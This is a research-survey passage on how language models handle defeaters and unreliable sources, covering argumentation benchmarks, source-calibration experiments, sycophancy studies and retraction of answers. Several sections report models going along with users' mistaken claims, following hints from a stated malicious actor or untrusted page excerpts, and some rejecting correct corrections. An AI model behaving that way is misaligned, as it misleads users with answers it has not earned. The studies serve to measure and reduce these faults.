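ArgGYM, which Deveci and colleagues published in September 2026, requires models to name the kind of attack directly. It has 1,440 ASPIC+ problems, 120 for each of twelve tasks. In six of the tasks, the model analyses premises and rules, for example by translating a description into formal rules, tracing the argument for a claim, or predicting which claims change status after an update. In the other six, the model adds premises, rules or preferences to bring about a required result, such as defeating or defending a claim. An argumentation engine computes the correct analyses and checks the effect of each addition. A second, independently written engine matched it on every claim status and acceptance verdict across 11,400 evaluations.

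Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models from the Gemma, GPT-OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families, but none of Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, completely solving 82.4 per cent of problems at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was second with 62.9 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was third with 45.0 per cent. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B solved 29.0 per cent, and the smallest Qwen model solved none.

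Defeat diagnosis is the task closest to this subject. The model receives a claim that the engine does not accept. The model must give the claim's status, find every point where its support fails, name the attacker at each point, and say whether the attack undermines, undercuts or rebuts. Sometimes it must also explain why an attacker survives a counterattack. In one problem, the claim had three failed lines of support. One was undermined because it rested on a premise whose denial was stronger, one was undercut because it used a rule that another rule switched off, and one was rebutted because it passed through a conclusion that a preferred rule contradicted.

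Gemini 3.8 Flash completely solved only 57.5 per cent of these diagnoses, but it scored 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit. Since a complete solution scores 100, the rest must have averaged about 85. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest rate of complete solutions, at 60.8 per cent. The table compares three models at their best settings on four of the analysis tasks, with partial-credit scores in brackets.

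| Task | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a description into rules | 99.2% (97.5) | 67.5% (91.5) | 22.5% (64.1) |
| Give the status of several claims | 61.7% (97.1) | 34.2% (89.7) | 35.8% (88.7) |
| Diagnose why a claim fails | 57.5% (93.6) | 50.8% (88.2) | 39.2% (86.6) |
| Predict the effects of an update | 86.7% (98.3) | 46.7% (83.0) | 15.0% (71.8) |

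A model that labels an undercutting attack a rebuttal gets no credit for that point of failure. Suppose a claim fails at three points and no explanation of survival is required. A model that gives the right status and finds all three points but mislabels one attack scores about 72 out of 100. It would score higher if it left that point out, because every point it listed would then be correct. A wrong label and a wrong location lower the score equally, so the overall diagnosis score does not measure how often a model confuses undercutting with rebutting.

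In an analysis of 20 configurations, which did not include the Gemini models, 1,418 of the 1,878 failed diagnoses contained at least one false judgement. Another 416 contained nothing false but left out something required. Only 44 were cut off, unreadable or without an identifiable answer. So most of the failures were errors about the arguments rather than problems with the answer format.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's diagnosis score was 57.5 per cent at its low, medium and high reasoning settings, while its overall score rose from 61.5 to 82.4 per cent. More reasoning should have removed some careless slips, so the model may instead have a systematic problem with certain diagnoses, or a systematic disagreement with the answer key about what to list. The scoring is strict about what to list, and an answer that explains why an attacker survives gets zero if the problem did not call for the explanation.

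DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 73.3 per cent of diagnoses on problems where arguments were compared by their weakest link, but only 28.3 per cent where they were compared by their last rule. Undercutting attacks in ASPIC+ succeed whatever the preferences, so a difference this large suggests that the model had trouble with the other two kinds of attack. However, the two sets contain different problems and may differ in other ways.

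Across the benchmark, weakest-link comparisons were usually harder than last-link ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9 per cent of last-link problems and 71.8 per cent of weakest-link problems. This is unfortunate for assistants that handle evidence, because weakest-link is the better principle for that task.

### What ArgGYM means by "undecided"

Models classify each claim as "justified", "overruled" or "undecided". In 16 of the 20 configurations, they were less accurate on claims whose correct status was "undecided" than on otherwise similar claims. Current models thus seem worse at recognising that a claim is undecided than at judging whether it is justified or overruled. Long chains of reasoning lowered accuracy in 19 of the 20 configurations.

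ArgGYM calls a claim "overruled" when every argument for it is defeated, including when an undercutter defeats the only one. If the frozen page is the only source, "the bridge is open" is therefore overruled, although nobody has argued that the bridge is closed. "Undecided" applies to standoffs, such as the one between Jones and Smith about the rain. An assistant that used ArgGYM's labels would need to check the status of "the bridge is closed" separately before telling a user anything about a closure.

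The construction tasks come closer to testing the difference between losing a conclusion and gaining its contrary. In one kind, the model must make an accepted claim overruled, but the goal does not require an argument for the opposite claim. In another, the opposite claim must also become justified. Gemini 3.8 Flash at its medium setting solved 98.3 per cent of the first kind and 76.7 per cent of the second, as one would expect if establishing a contrary claim is harder. Not all weaker models show this pattern. GPT-OSS-120B at its highest setting solved 13.3 per cent of the first kind and 30.8 per cent of the second, so the other demands of the tasks also matter.

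One reference solution for the second kind takes an existing premise and adds two strict rules. One rule concludes that the target claim is false, and the other undercuts a defeasible rule elsewhere in the problem.

In all these problems, an undercutter is easy to spot because the notation explicitly denies that a named rule applies. The sentence about the library's opening hours does not mention the rule about essays, so a reader has to know that people cannot study in a closed library to recognise it as an undercutter. Gemini 3.8 Flash's near-perfect score on translating descriptions may not show that it can do this, because ArgGYM builds its descriptions from templates that express such distinctions in controlled language.

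### Training on the formal problems

Deveci and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on newly generated ArgGYM problems using reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it is rewarded. The engine gave a full reward for a complete solution and, on four analysis tasks, a smaller one for a partly correct answer. On 1,440 problems not used in training, the model's rate of complete solutions rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent.

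The model had not simply memorised its training examples, because its score also rose from 15.5 to 45.2 per cent on combinations of task and difficulty absent from its training. On the three most complex levels, all of them beyond its training, the score rose from 6.2 to 38.4 per cent.

Most of the improvement came from the construction tasks, where success rose from 24.4 to 80.0 per cent. On the analysis tasks it rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent, mainly in assigning statuses, translating descriptions and predicting the effects of updates. Defeat diagnosis, the only other task with partial rewards, was not among those that improved most. The model improved much more at changing an argument to get a required result than at explaining why an existing argument fails, which an assistant needs to do when it tells a user why it is withdrawing an answer.

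The training did not improve the Belief-R score, which went from 49.9 to 49.6. The trained model still almost never revised a conclusion when it should have. The DEFREASING score barely changed, from 70.0 to 70.2 per cent. The δ-NLI score rose slightly, from 82.4 to 84.4 per cent, partly because the trained model more often gave a readable answer. Scores rose by 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points on BoardgameQA and LogicNMR, which state their rules, exceptions and priorities explicitly. The score on LogicBench's yes-or-no questions about nonmonotonic reasoning fell by 2.0 points.

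This pattern suggests that the model learned to compute with attacks that are already written down. But Belief-R requires it to recognise from general knowledge that a new sentence describes an obstacle. If the model fails at that step, connecting it to a perfect argumentation engine would not help, because the engine would never receive the attack. The evidence comes from a single training run on one small model, and a larger model might transfer more of what it learned to Belief-R.

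### Withdrawing a prediction without denying it

In *DeFAb*, Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026) reward a model for withdrawing a prediction without requiring it to prove the opposite. They turn records from the Gene Ontology, a curated database about what genes do, into small theories made of facts and rules. In the revision tasks, an observation contradicts one of the theory's predictions, and the model has to write an exception. A program then works out what the revised theory predicts. The answer passes if the disputed prediction is gone and every other prediction remains.

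The observation is rebutting evidence because it contradicts the prediction. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave it out of the theory, because adding it as a fact could settle the matter without any exception. They score whether the model can block a default, and they distinguish the absence of a proof from a proof of the contrary. DERELAB's instructions for category problems blur this distinction.

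In DeFAb's logic, the exception can be a blocking rule, which blocks a conclusion without supporting its denial. This resembles an undercutter, but it applies to the conclusion instead of one inference, so it stops every argument for that conclusion that does not have priority. If an assistant represented the freeze as a blocking rule against "the bridge is open", it would also reject the cyclist's report of having ridden across that morning. To avoid this, it would have to give the cyclist's argument priority, or remove the page's rule instead of adding a blocking rule.

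The main evaluation contains 336 tasks. The model supplies a missing fact in 150, a missing rule in another 150, and an exception in the remaining 36. Cooper and colleagues gave six models every task in two prompt formats. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 336 tasks in both.

The other four models failed 1,054 times between them, but most of these failures were unrelated to reasoning. In 652 cases the response broke the rules for a valid answer, and in 366 it reached the length limit. Only 36 responses were acceptable in form but failed to achieve the required change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 tasks in one format and all 336 in the other, and all its failures came from the form of the answer. No acceptable exception removed a prediction that should have stayed. Judging by success rates alone, a reader would have wrongly concluded that several of these models could not revise a theory.

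The perfect scores are less impressive than they seem, because simple symbolic procedures also solve all 336 tasks. A revision passes if it exempts only the observed entity. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up example in which a theory says that birds fly, but an observed penguin does not. The right exception covers penguins. If the revision exempts only the observed penguin, the conflict is resolved but the theory still predicts that the next penguin will fly, while exempting all birds loses good predictions about sparrows.

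An assistant could make the same mistake with the frozen page. It might stop relying on the page for the bridge the user asked about, then cite it an hour later for another bridge on the same list. Cooper and colleagues are developing tasks that would detect this mistake by requiring an assistant to apply the exception to certain other cases but not to the rest. In the status page example, an assistant would pass if it dropped every entry supported only by the assumption that the page was up to date, and kept entries that the agency had confirmed by telephone.

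## Whether language models discount a source they are told is unreliable

Benchmarks such as ArgGYM state each undercutter as a formal rule. In ordinary use, the most common undercutter for language models is probably a doubt about a source, such as news that a website's articles are published without careful fact-checking or that a journal has retracted a paper. Experimenters can measure responses to such doubts precisely by telling a model how accurate a source is and checking whether the model's confidence in the source's answer changes by the right amount. The source's accuracy and the number of possible answers determine that amount.

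### Hints from a dog

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested three small open-weight models on four-option questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge. They added a hint to each question, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)", and used the same wording for a friend and a professor. They picked which option to suggest without regard to whether it was right. They had each model reason through each question hundreds of times, with and without the hint, to estimate how much the hint changed the probability of the suggested answer.

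The dog's opinion raised the log-odds of its answer by an average of 2.40 in Qwen 3.5-2B and 2.08 in Gemma 4-E2B, which multiplies the odds by about 11 and 8. If a source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, shifts of this size would be appropriate for a source that is right 79 or 73 per cent of the time. The professor's opinion produced shifts of 3.86 and 3.42, which would be appropriate for a source that is right 94 or 91 per cent of the time. Both models therefore gave the professor more weight than the dog, but they still treated the dog as a fairly good source. In one response, a third model, SmolLM3-3B, reasoned that the user was probably not an expert but that their dog was.

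These responses were close in form to what Bayes' rule requires. The average shift was about the same whether a model initially gave the suggested answer a low or high probability, except near certainty. The other three options also kept roughly the same probabilities relative to one another. The main error was in the size of the shift.

A user who mentions a dog may be joking about their own opinion, so Guo and colleagues also tested Qwen and Gemma on 200 questions each with an explicit figure for the source's accuracy. The prompt described a predictor that was right with a stated probability and otherwise chose among the three wrong options with equal probability, then gave the predictor's answer. The table shows the average change in log-odds for seven of the nine stated accuracies.

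| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rules the answer out | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 100% | Makes the answer certain | +4.41 | +2.10 |

Only the 25 per cent row is a pure case of undercutting, because a predictor with that accuracy does no better than a blind guess among four options. Without a hint, both models chose the answer that the hint would suggest about 49 per cent of the time. Adding the hint should not have changed that figure, but it rose to 85 per cent in Qwen and 72 per cent in Gemma.

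When a predictor is right less than 25 per cent of the time, its prediction is evidence against the answer it names. If the predictor is never right, that answer must be wrong, yet Qwen chose it 79 per cent of the time and Gemma 73 per cent.

Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent increased the shift by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, whereas Bayes' rule gives an increase of 5.89. Qwen's average shift was almost exactly right at 95 per cent, but Qwen responds to nearly every source as if it were good. A test that used only very good sources would therefore have made it look well calibrated.

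### Compared with contrary evidence

When the hint was that a professor thought the answer was not X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The professor's denial is rebutting evidence, so both models responded to a rebuttal in the right direction, even though they failed to discount a worthless source.

The contrast is clearest for the predictor that is never right. If it predicts X, the answer is not X, just as if an infallible source had denied X. But the reader has to infer this by combining the prediction with what is known about the predictor, whereas the reader can accept the professor's denial as stated. Undercutting also requires combining a claim with information about its source, which may be why small models handle it badly.

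However, the denials came from a professor and covered 800 questions per model, while the stated accuracies described an anonymous predictor and covered 200. The gap between the figures therefore does not measure how much better the models handle rebuttal.

The models also received the hint and the doubt about its source together. On Pollock's account, a defeater blocks an inference whether or not anyone has drawn it, so this still counts as undercutting. But the experiment tests whether a model initially gives a poor source too much weight, not whether it withdraws an answer it has already accepted. The models are also very small, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, because taking up to 500 reasoned answers per question from a large model would have cost too much.

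### Malicious sources and explicit warnings

Plain words reduced the shift toward the suggested answer more than numbers did. When Guo and colleagues attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift was only 0.44 in each model, about a fifth of the shift for the dog. It still should not have been positive, because a liar who knows the right answer will avoid naming it, so the suggestion is evidence against X. If the liar doesn't know the answer, the suggestion is no evidence either way.

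Results varied a lot around these averages. In some responses the models treated the suggestion as an instruction, and in others they rejected it because of the stated intent. Models also tended to follow the malicious actor on the same questions where they readily followed ordinary hints. Among Qwen's questions with a wrong suggestion, the malicious hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19.1 percentage points on the 20% where a friend's hint had the most effect, compared with 5.9 points on a comparable random selection.

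The test closest to an assistant's normal work put the hint in an excerpt supposedly taken from an external question-and-answer page. In one condition, the excerpt followed a one-sentence warning that it was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its suggested answer.

| Model and source in the excerpt | Shift without the warning | Shift with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, professor | +3.67 | +1.71 |
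| Qwen, dog | +2.01 | +0.99 |
| Gemma, professor | +3.60 | +2.06 |
| Gemma, dog | +3.18 | +1.63 |

The warning removed roughly half of the excerpt's influence. Some remaining influence might be reasonable if untrusted pages are still right more often than chance, but the models were told not to rely on the answer at all. In the bridge example, an assistant's credence in "open" rises from 0.6 to 0.93 after it reads a live page. If news of the freeze removed only half of that change in log-odds, the credence would fall to 0.82 instead of returning to 0.6.

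Training may be part of the cause. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny network on invented questions with two sources, one informative and one worthless, until it responded to each roughly as it should. They then rewarded it for choosing the suggested answer, whichever source suggested it. Afterwards it also followed the worthless source, though less than the informative one. Commercial training that rewards agreement could have a similar effect, but the researchers could not check this because they did not have the intermediate versions of Qwen and Gemma.

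### Frontier models and credible sources

Larger models seem to discount unreliable sources better in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026). The study tested two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and two from OpenAI, the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. The researchers took questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that a model had answered correctly, and added a claim that a plausible wrong answer was right. When they described the source of the claim as correct 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, the models adopted its answer more often as the stated accuracy rose.

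This contrasts less with the small models than it seems, because Qwen's shift also grew with stated accuracy. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so even a source that is right 20 per cent of the time does twice as well as chance and deserves a little weight. None of the three stated accuracies therefore described a worthless source. Counting how often a model switches answers also does not show whether it gave the source the right weight. The frontier models respond in the right direction, but this experiment does not show how they would treat a source they should ignore.

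Researchers usually explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken view, as learned approval-seeking. Shapira and colleagues' main argument is that factual sycophancy is mostly a fault in the useful process by which a model revises its answer in light of what it reads. They argue that the model gives the user's unsupported assertion too much weight as evidence.

Several results fit this explanation. Experts and reference works swayed the models far more often than users did. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. In another experiment, the prompt stated that only a private grader would see the answer, so agreeing could not please the user, but the user's mistaken belief still had about as much effect. Comprehension questions and a side task in which the best choice depended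 on whether the user would see the response indicated that the models had understood the arrangement.

But users influenced the models more than an uncredentialed third party did, so the models seem to give a user's opinion some extra weight just because it is the user's. Answers from a lookup tool also influenced the models strongly, and most models were influenced nearly as much when a user merely reported that a tool had given the answer. A user could therefore make a false claim more persuasive by attributing it to a tool that nobody had consulted. To discount such claims, an assistant has to assess whether the user's report is reliable as well as whether the tool is.

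### Resisting users and resisting good sources

A model can avoid sycophancy by rarely changing its answers. To test for this, the researchers added questions that the models had initially got wrong and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. These questions made up half of the total. Claude Opus 5 adopted the right answer 21 per cent of the time when the user suggested it and 27 per cent when the credible source did. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent.

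Opus 5 often rejected users' mistaken claims, but it also often rejected credible sources, including when they were right. A benchmark that tested only users' mistaken claims would rank it far ahead. Sonnet 5 deferred too readily to users, but it distinguished more between the two kinds of source. Its two figures differed by 20 percentage points, compared with 6 for Opus 5.

Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy had the same drawback. They mentioned only users, but they also made models less likely to adopt answers from credible sources. The two effects were strongly correlated, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for two older open-weight models. This could matter for undercutting, because a notice that a status page is frozen is also a claim that the assistant reads. An assistant trained to resist what it reads might ignore the notice and keep relying on the page, though the study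 did not test this.

To find out whether deference to users and responsiveness to sources share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues directly altered the open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of the billions of weights in the relevant parts of a model, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the likelihood of sycophantic answers and how much it would disturb ordinary ones. They then zeroed 1,000 weights that scored high on the first estimate but not on the second. The examples they used to select the weights contained no sources other than users.

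On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, Llama gave in to the user 37.5 per cent of the time, down from 57.4 per cent, and Qwen 29.4 per cent, down from 51.3 per cent. Zeroing random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect on these rates. Both models scored about as well as before on most tests of general ability, but they also responded less to reliable sources (see the log-odds in the table).

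| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Llama lost 53 per cent of its response to reliable corrections but only 35 per cent of its response to users' mistakes, which is an undesirable result. Qwen lost 25 and 42 per cent respectively, so the damage to the response to reliable corrections depends on the model. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85 per cent when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples. The two behaviours therefore seem to share only part of their mechanism.

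The experiment provides little evidence about undercutting. In the prompts labelled "doubt", a user or expert states that a particular option is incorrect, which is rebutting evidence. No prompt included a statement that the textbook was out of date or that the expert had been guessing.

Both models also gave up correct answers more often when the user added a thin justification, such as a claim that the wording of the question ruled out the other choices. Qwen did so in 38 per cent of cases when the user simply pushed back and in 72 per cent when the user added a justification. For Llama, the figures were 85 and 90 per cent. A model that gives weight to a justification without checking it could also accept a bad reason for distrusting a good source.

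### Hearsay and lucky guesses

People often learn things second-hand without knowing how reliable the speaker is. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees wet ground and umbrellas and infers that it has rained. The inference weakens if they learn that there was a water-splashing festival nearby. It should normally weaken less if they learn only that someone said there was one, because the speaker may be wrong.

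Jhang took everyday scenarios from δ-NLI, each with one fact that strengthens a conclusion and one that weakens it. The models gave a probability for the conclusion before and after each fact. Some prompts presented the fact as something the reader had learned, and others began with "Someone said that". In 13 of the 15 configurations tested, the hearsay wording reduced the probability's average movement in the expected direction by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average movement fell by 5.4 points, from 25.3.

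How large the discount should be depends on who "someone" is, so there is no standard for it, and Jhang does not claim that these discounts are right or wrong. But doubt about an anonymous speaker is a reason to discount facts both for and against a conclusion, and some models discounted one kind much more than the other. GPT-6.1 Sol discounted hearsay against a conclusion more. Weakening facts lowered the probability it gave the conclusion by 24.7 points when stated directly and 16.5 as hearsay, while strengthening facts raised it by 25.9 and 23.3 points. OLMo-2-7B did the reverse. Its response to strengthening facts fell from 14.4 points to 4.7 when they were hearsay, while its response to weakening facts stayed at about 26.

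Hearsay also made some models move in the wrong direction more often. The share of such moves rose from 9.2 to 11.7 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3 to 22.1 per cent for OLMo-2. Jhang interprets this as a change in the direction of movement, not only a reduction in its size. But part of the increase could be chance, because a model's answers vary between attempts, and this variation can more easily reverse the real movement when that movement is small.

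*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), an earlier study of older models, found that whether models discount an unreliable source depends on how one measures confidence. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, read passages that supported the right answer to a science question. In some passages the support came from a reputable source, and in others from an anonymous online post or a private individual. The passages also varied in how detailed, recent and experimental the evidence was. Overall, stronger passages raised the models' stated confidence and the consistency of their repeated answers, but did not reliably raise the probability that the models assigned to the words of the answer. They did not always make the answers more accurate either.

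In other passages, the author reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. This is close to an undercut reason, since the passage shows that its author had no good grounds. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the science questions rose from 67 to 85 per cent with such passages, while its stated confidence stayed at about 84 per cent. The model evidently used the answers it was given. Its higher accuracy is not evidence of good judgement, because the guesses were always right.

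Kim and colleagues' results also show that worthless evidence can make a model too doubtful of an answer it already had, as well as too ready to accept a new one. Passages about a different question should have changed nothing, but they lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 85 to 71 per cent and its accuracy from 67 to 53 per cent. GPT-4o's confidence fell from 93 to 86 per cent and its accuracy from 73 to 70 per cent. Passages from an entirely different field did less damage.

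### Several reports with one origin

Learning that two news reports copied the same press release undercuts the second report's support for the first. The same is true of learning that the navigation app copies the status page.

Reports can also be partly independent, for instance when three reporters attend the same briefing and each makes their own mistakes in writing it up. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test for such cases. Two sources each send three reports on whether a claim is true, and each report has a 65 per cent chance of being right. The test varies the correlation between errors in the same source's reports, from 0 to 1. The prompt states all of this, so Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that the claim is true.

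The table's second column gives the correct combined weight of three agreeing reports from one source, counting one independent report as 1. The third column gives the credence they would justify, starting from 50 per cent. The last column gives the weight that best fits Claude Haiku 5.5's answers.

| Correlation | Correct weight | Credence justified | Haiku 5.5's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 |
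| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

Haiku 5.5 overcounted throughout and treated three identical copies almost as if they were independent. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the initial probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right, with weights of 1.70 and 1.27 at the two intermediate levels.

These two models can therefore use stated facts about reliability and common origin very precisely. They did much better than the small models did with the anonymous predictor, but the tasks differed. This one is a probability problem in which the prompt supplies every number and the model has no prior belief about the answer. Opus 5.5 and Sol also reasoned before answering, whereas Haiku 5.5 and Luna ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the difference between the pairs may have as much to do with reasoning as with size.

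A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use each source's earliest report and ignore the others. When the reports were independent, Opus 5.5 and Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and their answers went from nearly perfect to typically about 21 percentage points off. The instruction made Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. Luna rarely gave the answer the instruction required, yet its answers improved slightly. Judging the instruction only by how well models obeyed it would therefore have been misleading.

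In practice, nobody tells an assistant how closely two web pages are related, and an assistant that notices the relation may still not take it into account. Shao and colleagues cite findings by Krishna and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues that models could recognise signs of common origin or unreliability without using them. According to Jhang, Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer claims from institutions to those from individuals and social media, but that this preference reverses once the less credible claim appears several times.

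### When the doubt comes later

In most of these experiments, the model receives information about the source along with the source's claim. A later warning is harder to act on, because the right correction depends on how much of the model's answer came from that source. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's current answer is a poor guide to the evidence behind it.

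One study gave nine open-weight models evidence about a coin, either as a list of tosses or as a count of heads and tails, then added new tosses and measured how far each model's prediction moved. An ideal reasoner would give 64 old tosses the same weight as 64 new ones in either form. Across the models, the 64 old tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed them, and of 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models did no better than the smallest. When a model first wrote out the totals as part of its reasoning, the old tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 new ones in either form.

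Li and colleagues conclude that the models hold an answer without the evidence for it, and judge how well supported it is each time from the text in their context. If so, an assistant could still respond properly to a late warning while the status page's listing remained in the conversation, but not after it had summarized the conversation as "the bridge is open".

### Retracted papers

Retraction here means a journal withdrawing its endorsement of a paper, not a model taking back its own answer. Whether a retraction undercuts the finding or rebuts it depends on the reason. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, quotes *Nature*'s retraction notice for a superconductivity paper. According to the notice, the paper misdescribed where its materials came from, how the authors made their measurements and how they processed the data. This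 undercuts the finding, because the material might still be a superconductor but the paper is no longer a good reason to think so.

A retraction notice rebuts a finding when it includes contrary results. Suppose researchers discover that they swapped the labels of the two groups in a drug trial, and that the drug they had reported as saving lives actually increased deaths. Their notice gives readers reason to believe the opposite of the original claim. Proof of fabrication mainly undercuts a finding, but it may also rebut it a little, since researchers with a real effect have less need to invent one. If a journal retracts a paper because it duplicates an earlier one, the earlier paper still supports the finding, and only readers who counted both papers as evidence need to revise their confidence.

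A retraction notice that only undercuts a paper's evidence should return readers to what they would have believed without the paper. For a surprising claim about superconductivity, that may well mean believing the claim is false, even though the retraction is not evidence against it.

A model can't discount a retracted paper unless it knows about the retraction. Thelwall gave three open-weight models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. The journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the end of the models' training data. GPT-OSS-120B identified 29 as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B 19, so the models missed between 82 and 88 per cent.

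The three models had learned something about which papers were retracted, because all three correctly identified the same 14. Independent guesses at the same rates would have produced about one such match in every two experiments. The models also very rarely called a sound paper retracted. But when they denied that a paper was retracted, they often gave the reason that its title and abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they had searched the text instead of using what they had learned about the paper.

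Even when the models identified a retraction, their explanations were usually vague or wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, but the official notice described problems with the materials, measurements and data processing. Readers need the correct reason for a retraction to know what to believe afterwards.

Thelwall tested whether models know about retractions, but not whether they stop relying on a finding once they know. Three papers in a comparison set had titles beginning with "RETRACTED:", and the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers. An assistant with web access can check for such a notice before citing a paper, but it will miss the notice if it reads a copy saved before the retraction.

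## How language models retract answers, abstain and refer questions to others

When an assistant learns that its status page is frozen, lower confidence helps the user only if it changes what the assistant says or does. The assistant may need to retract an answer, abstain, or refer the question to someone better placed to settle it. Experimenters have studied all three actions but have rarely varied the kind of defeater that should prompt them.

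### Taking back an answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models correct themselves without prompting. They asked a model to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, placed one of the model's own answers after the question, and let the model continue writing. One wrong answer was Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. Yang and Jia kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separately about the person's birthplace or profession, so the model had the knowledge to reject every wrong answer in the test.

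That knowledge is rebutting evidence, because Clinton's birthplace shows that the answer is false. The right retraction is therefore "I was wrong". The test has no cases in which a model loses its grounds for an answer that might still be true.

In the table, recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracted, and precision is the share of retracted answers that were wrong. The second set of questions named a celebrity's lesser-known parent and asked for the celebrity's name.

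| Model | Recall, two-condition questions | Precision | Recall, celebrity questions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

The models seldom retracted answers, but they were usually right when they did. Llama sometimes failed to retract because it stopped too early. It ended its sentence immediately after 74 per cent of its answers to the two-condition questions, which left no chance to retract them. When Yang and Jia added "is" after the answer to make Llama continue, recall on those questions rose to 57.4 per cent. The addition made no real difference on the celebrity questions.

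Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on right and wrong answers to unrelated trivia questions. On the new questions, the probe was poor at predicting whether an answer was right but good at predicting whether the model would retract it. They take the probe to measure what the model believes as it writes, which can differ from what it says when asked directly. When they pushed the internal state at the end of the answer towards "incorrect", the models retracted more than 70 per cent of their answers. Pushing it towards "correct" almost stopped them from retracting.

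This is good evidence that the signal controls retraction, but a stronger signal does not make retraction more accurate. With the extra "is" and a push towards "incorrect", Llama retracted 97 per cent of its wrong answers to the two-condition questions, but about half of the answers it retracted were right. Yang and Jia raised precision to 81 per cent, with a recall of 74 per cent, by pushing only where a separate probe classified the answer as wrong. Training Llama on labelled examples gave a recall of 84.5 per cent and a precision of 78.2 per cent.

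The signal also ranges from "correct" to "incorrect", with no obvious place for "unsupported". If a developer used it to make an assistant drop an answer based on a frozen page, the assistant might say "the bridge is not open" when it should say that it doesn't know, though nobody has tested this. The models were also small and answered without extended reasoning. Yang and Jia note that reasoning models retract often but also explore unnecessary alternatives.

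Models sometimes give up true statements without being given a reason to doubt them. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open-weight models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then gave the models a list of 100 statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and asked again. The invented places have no bearing on the real ones, so the list neither rebuts nor undercuts the models' original answers. Yet models often gave up more than half of the true statements they had accepted. They generally gave up fewer after lists about familiar fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom.

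Dies and colleagues counted "false" and "neither true nor false" answers together, so their figures do not show how many models suspended judgement about Surat and how many denied that it is in India. One could defend "neither" as a sensible answer by arguing that a long list of invented places suggests that the whole conversation is about an invented world.

### Disagreement from another model

Contrary advice is rebutting evidence if the adviser does better than chance. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then presented advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent. The adviser's choice matched Gemma's, differed from it or was withheld. They showed Gemma its first answer in half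 of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the rest. They measured confidence from the probabilities that Gemma gave the two options.

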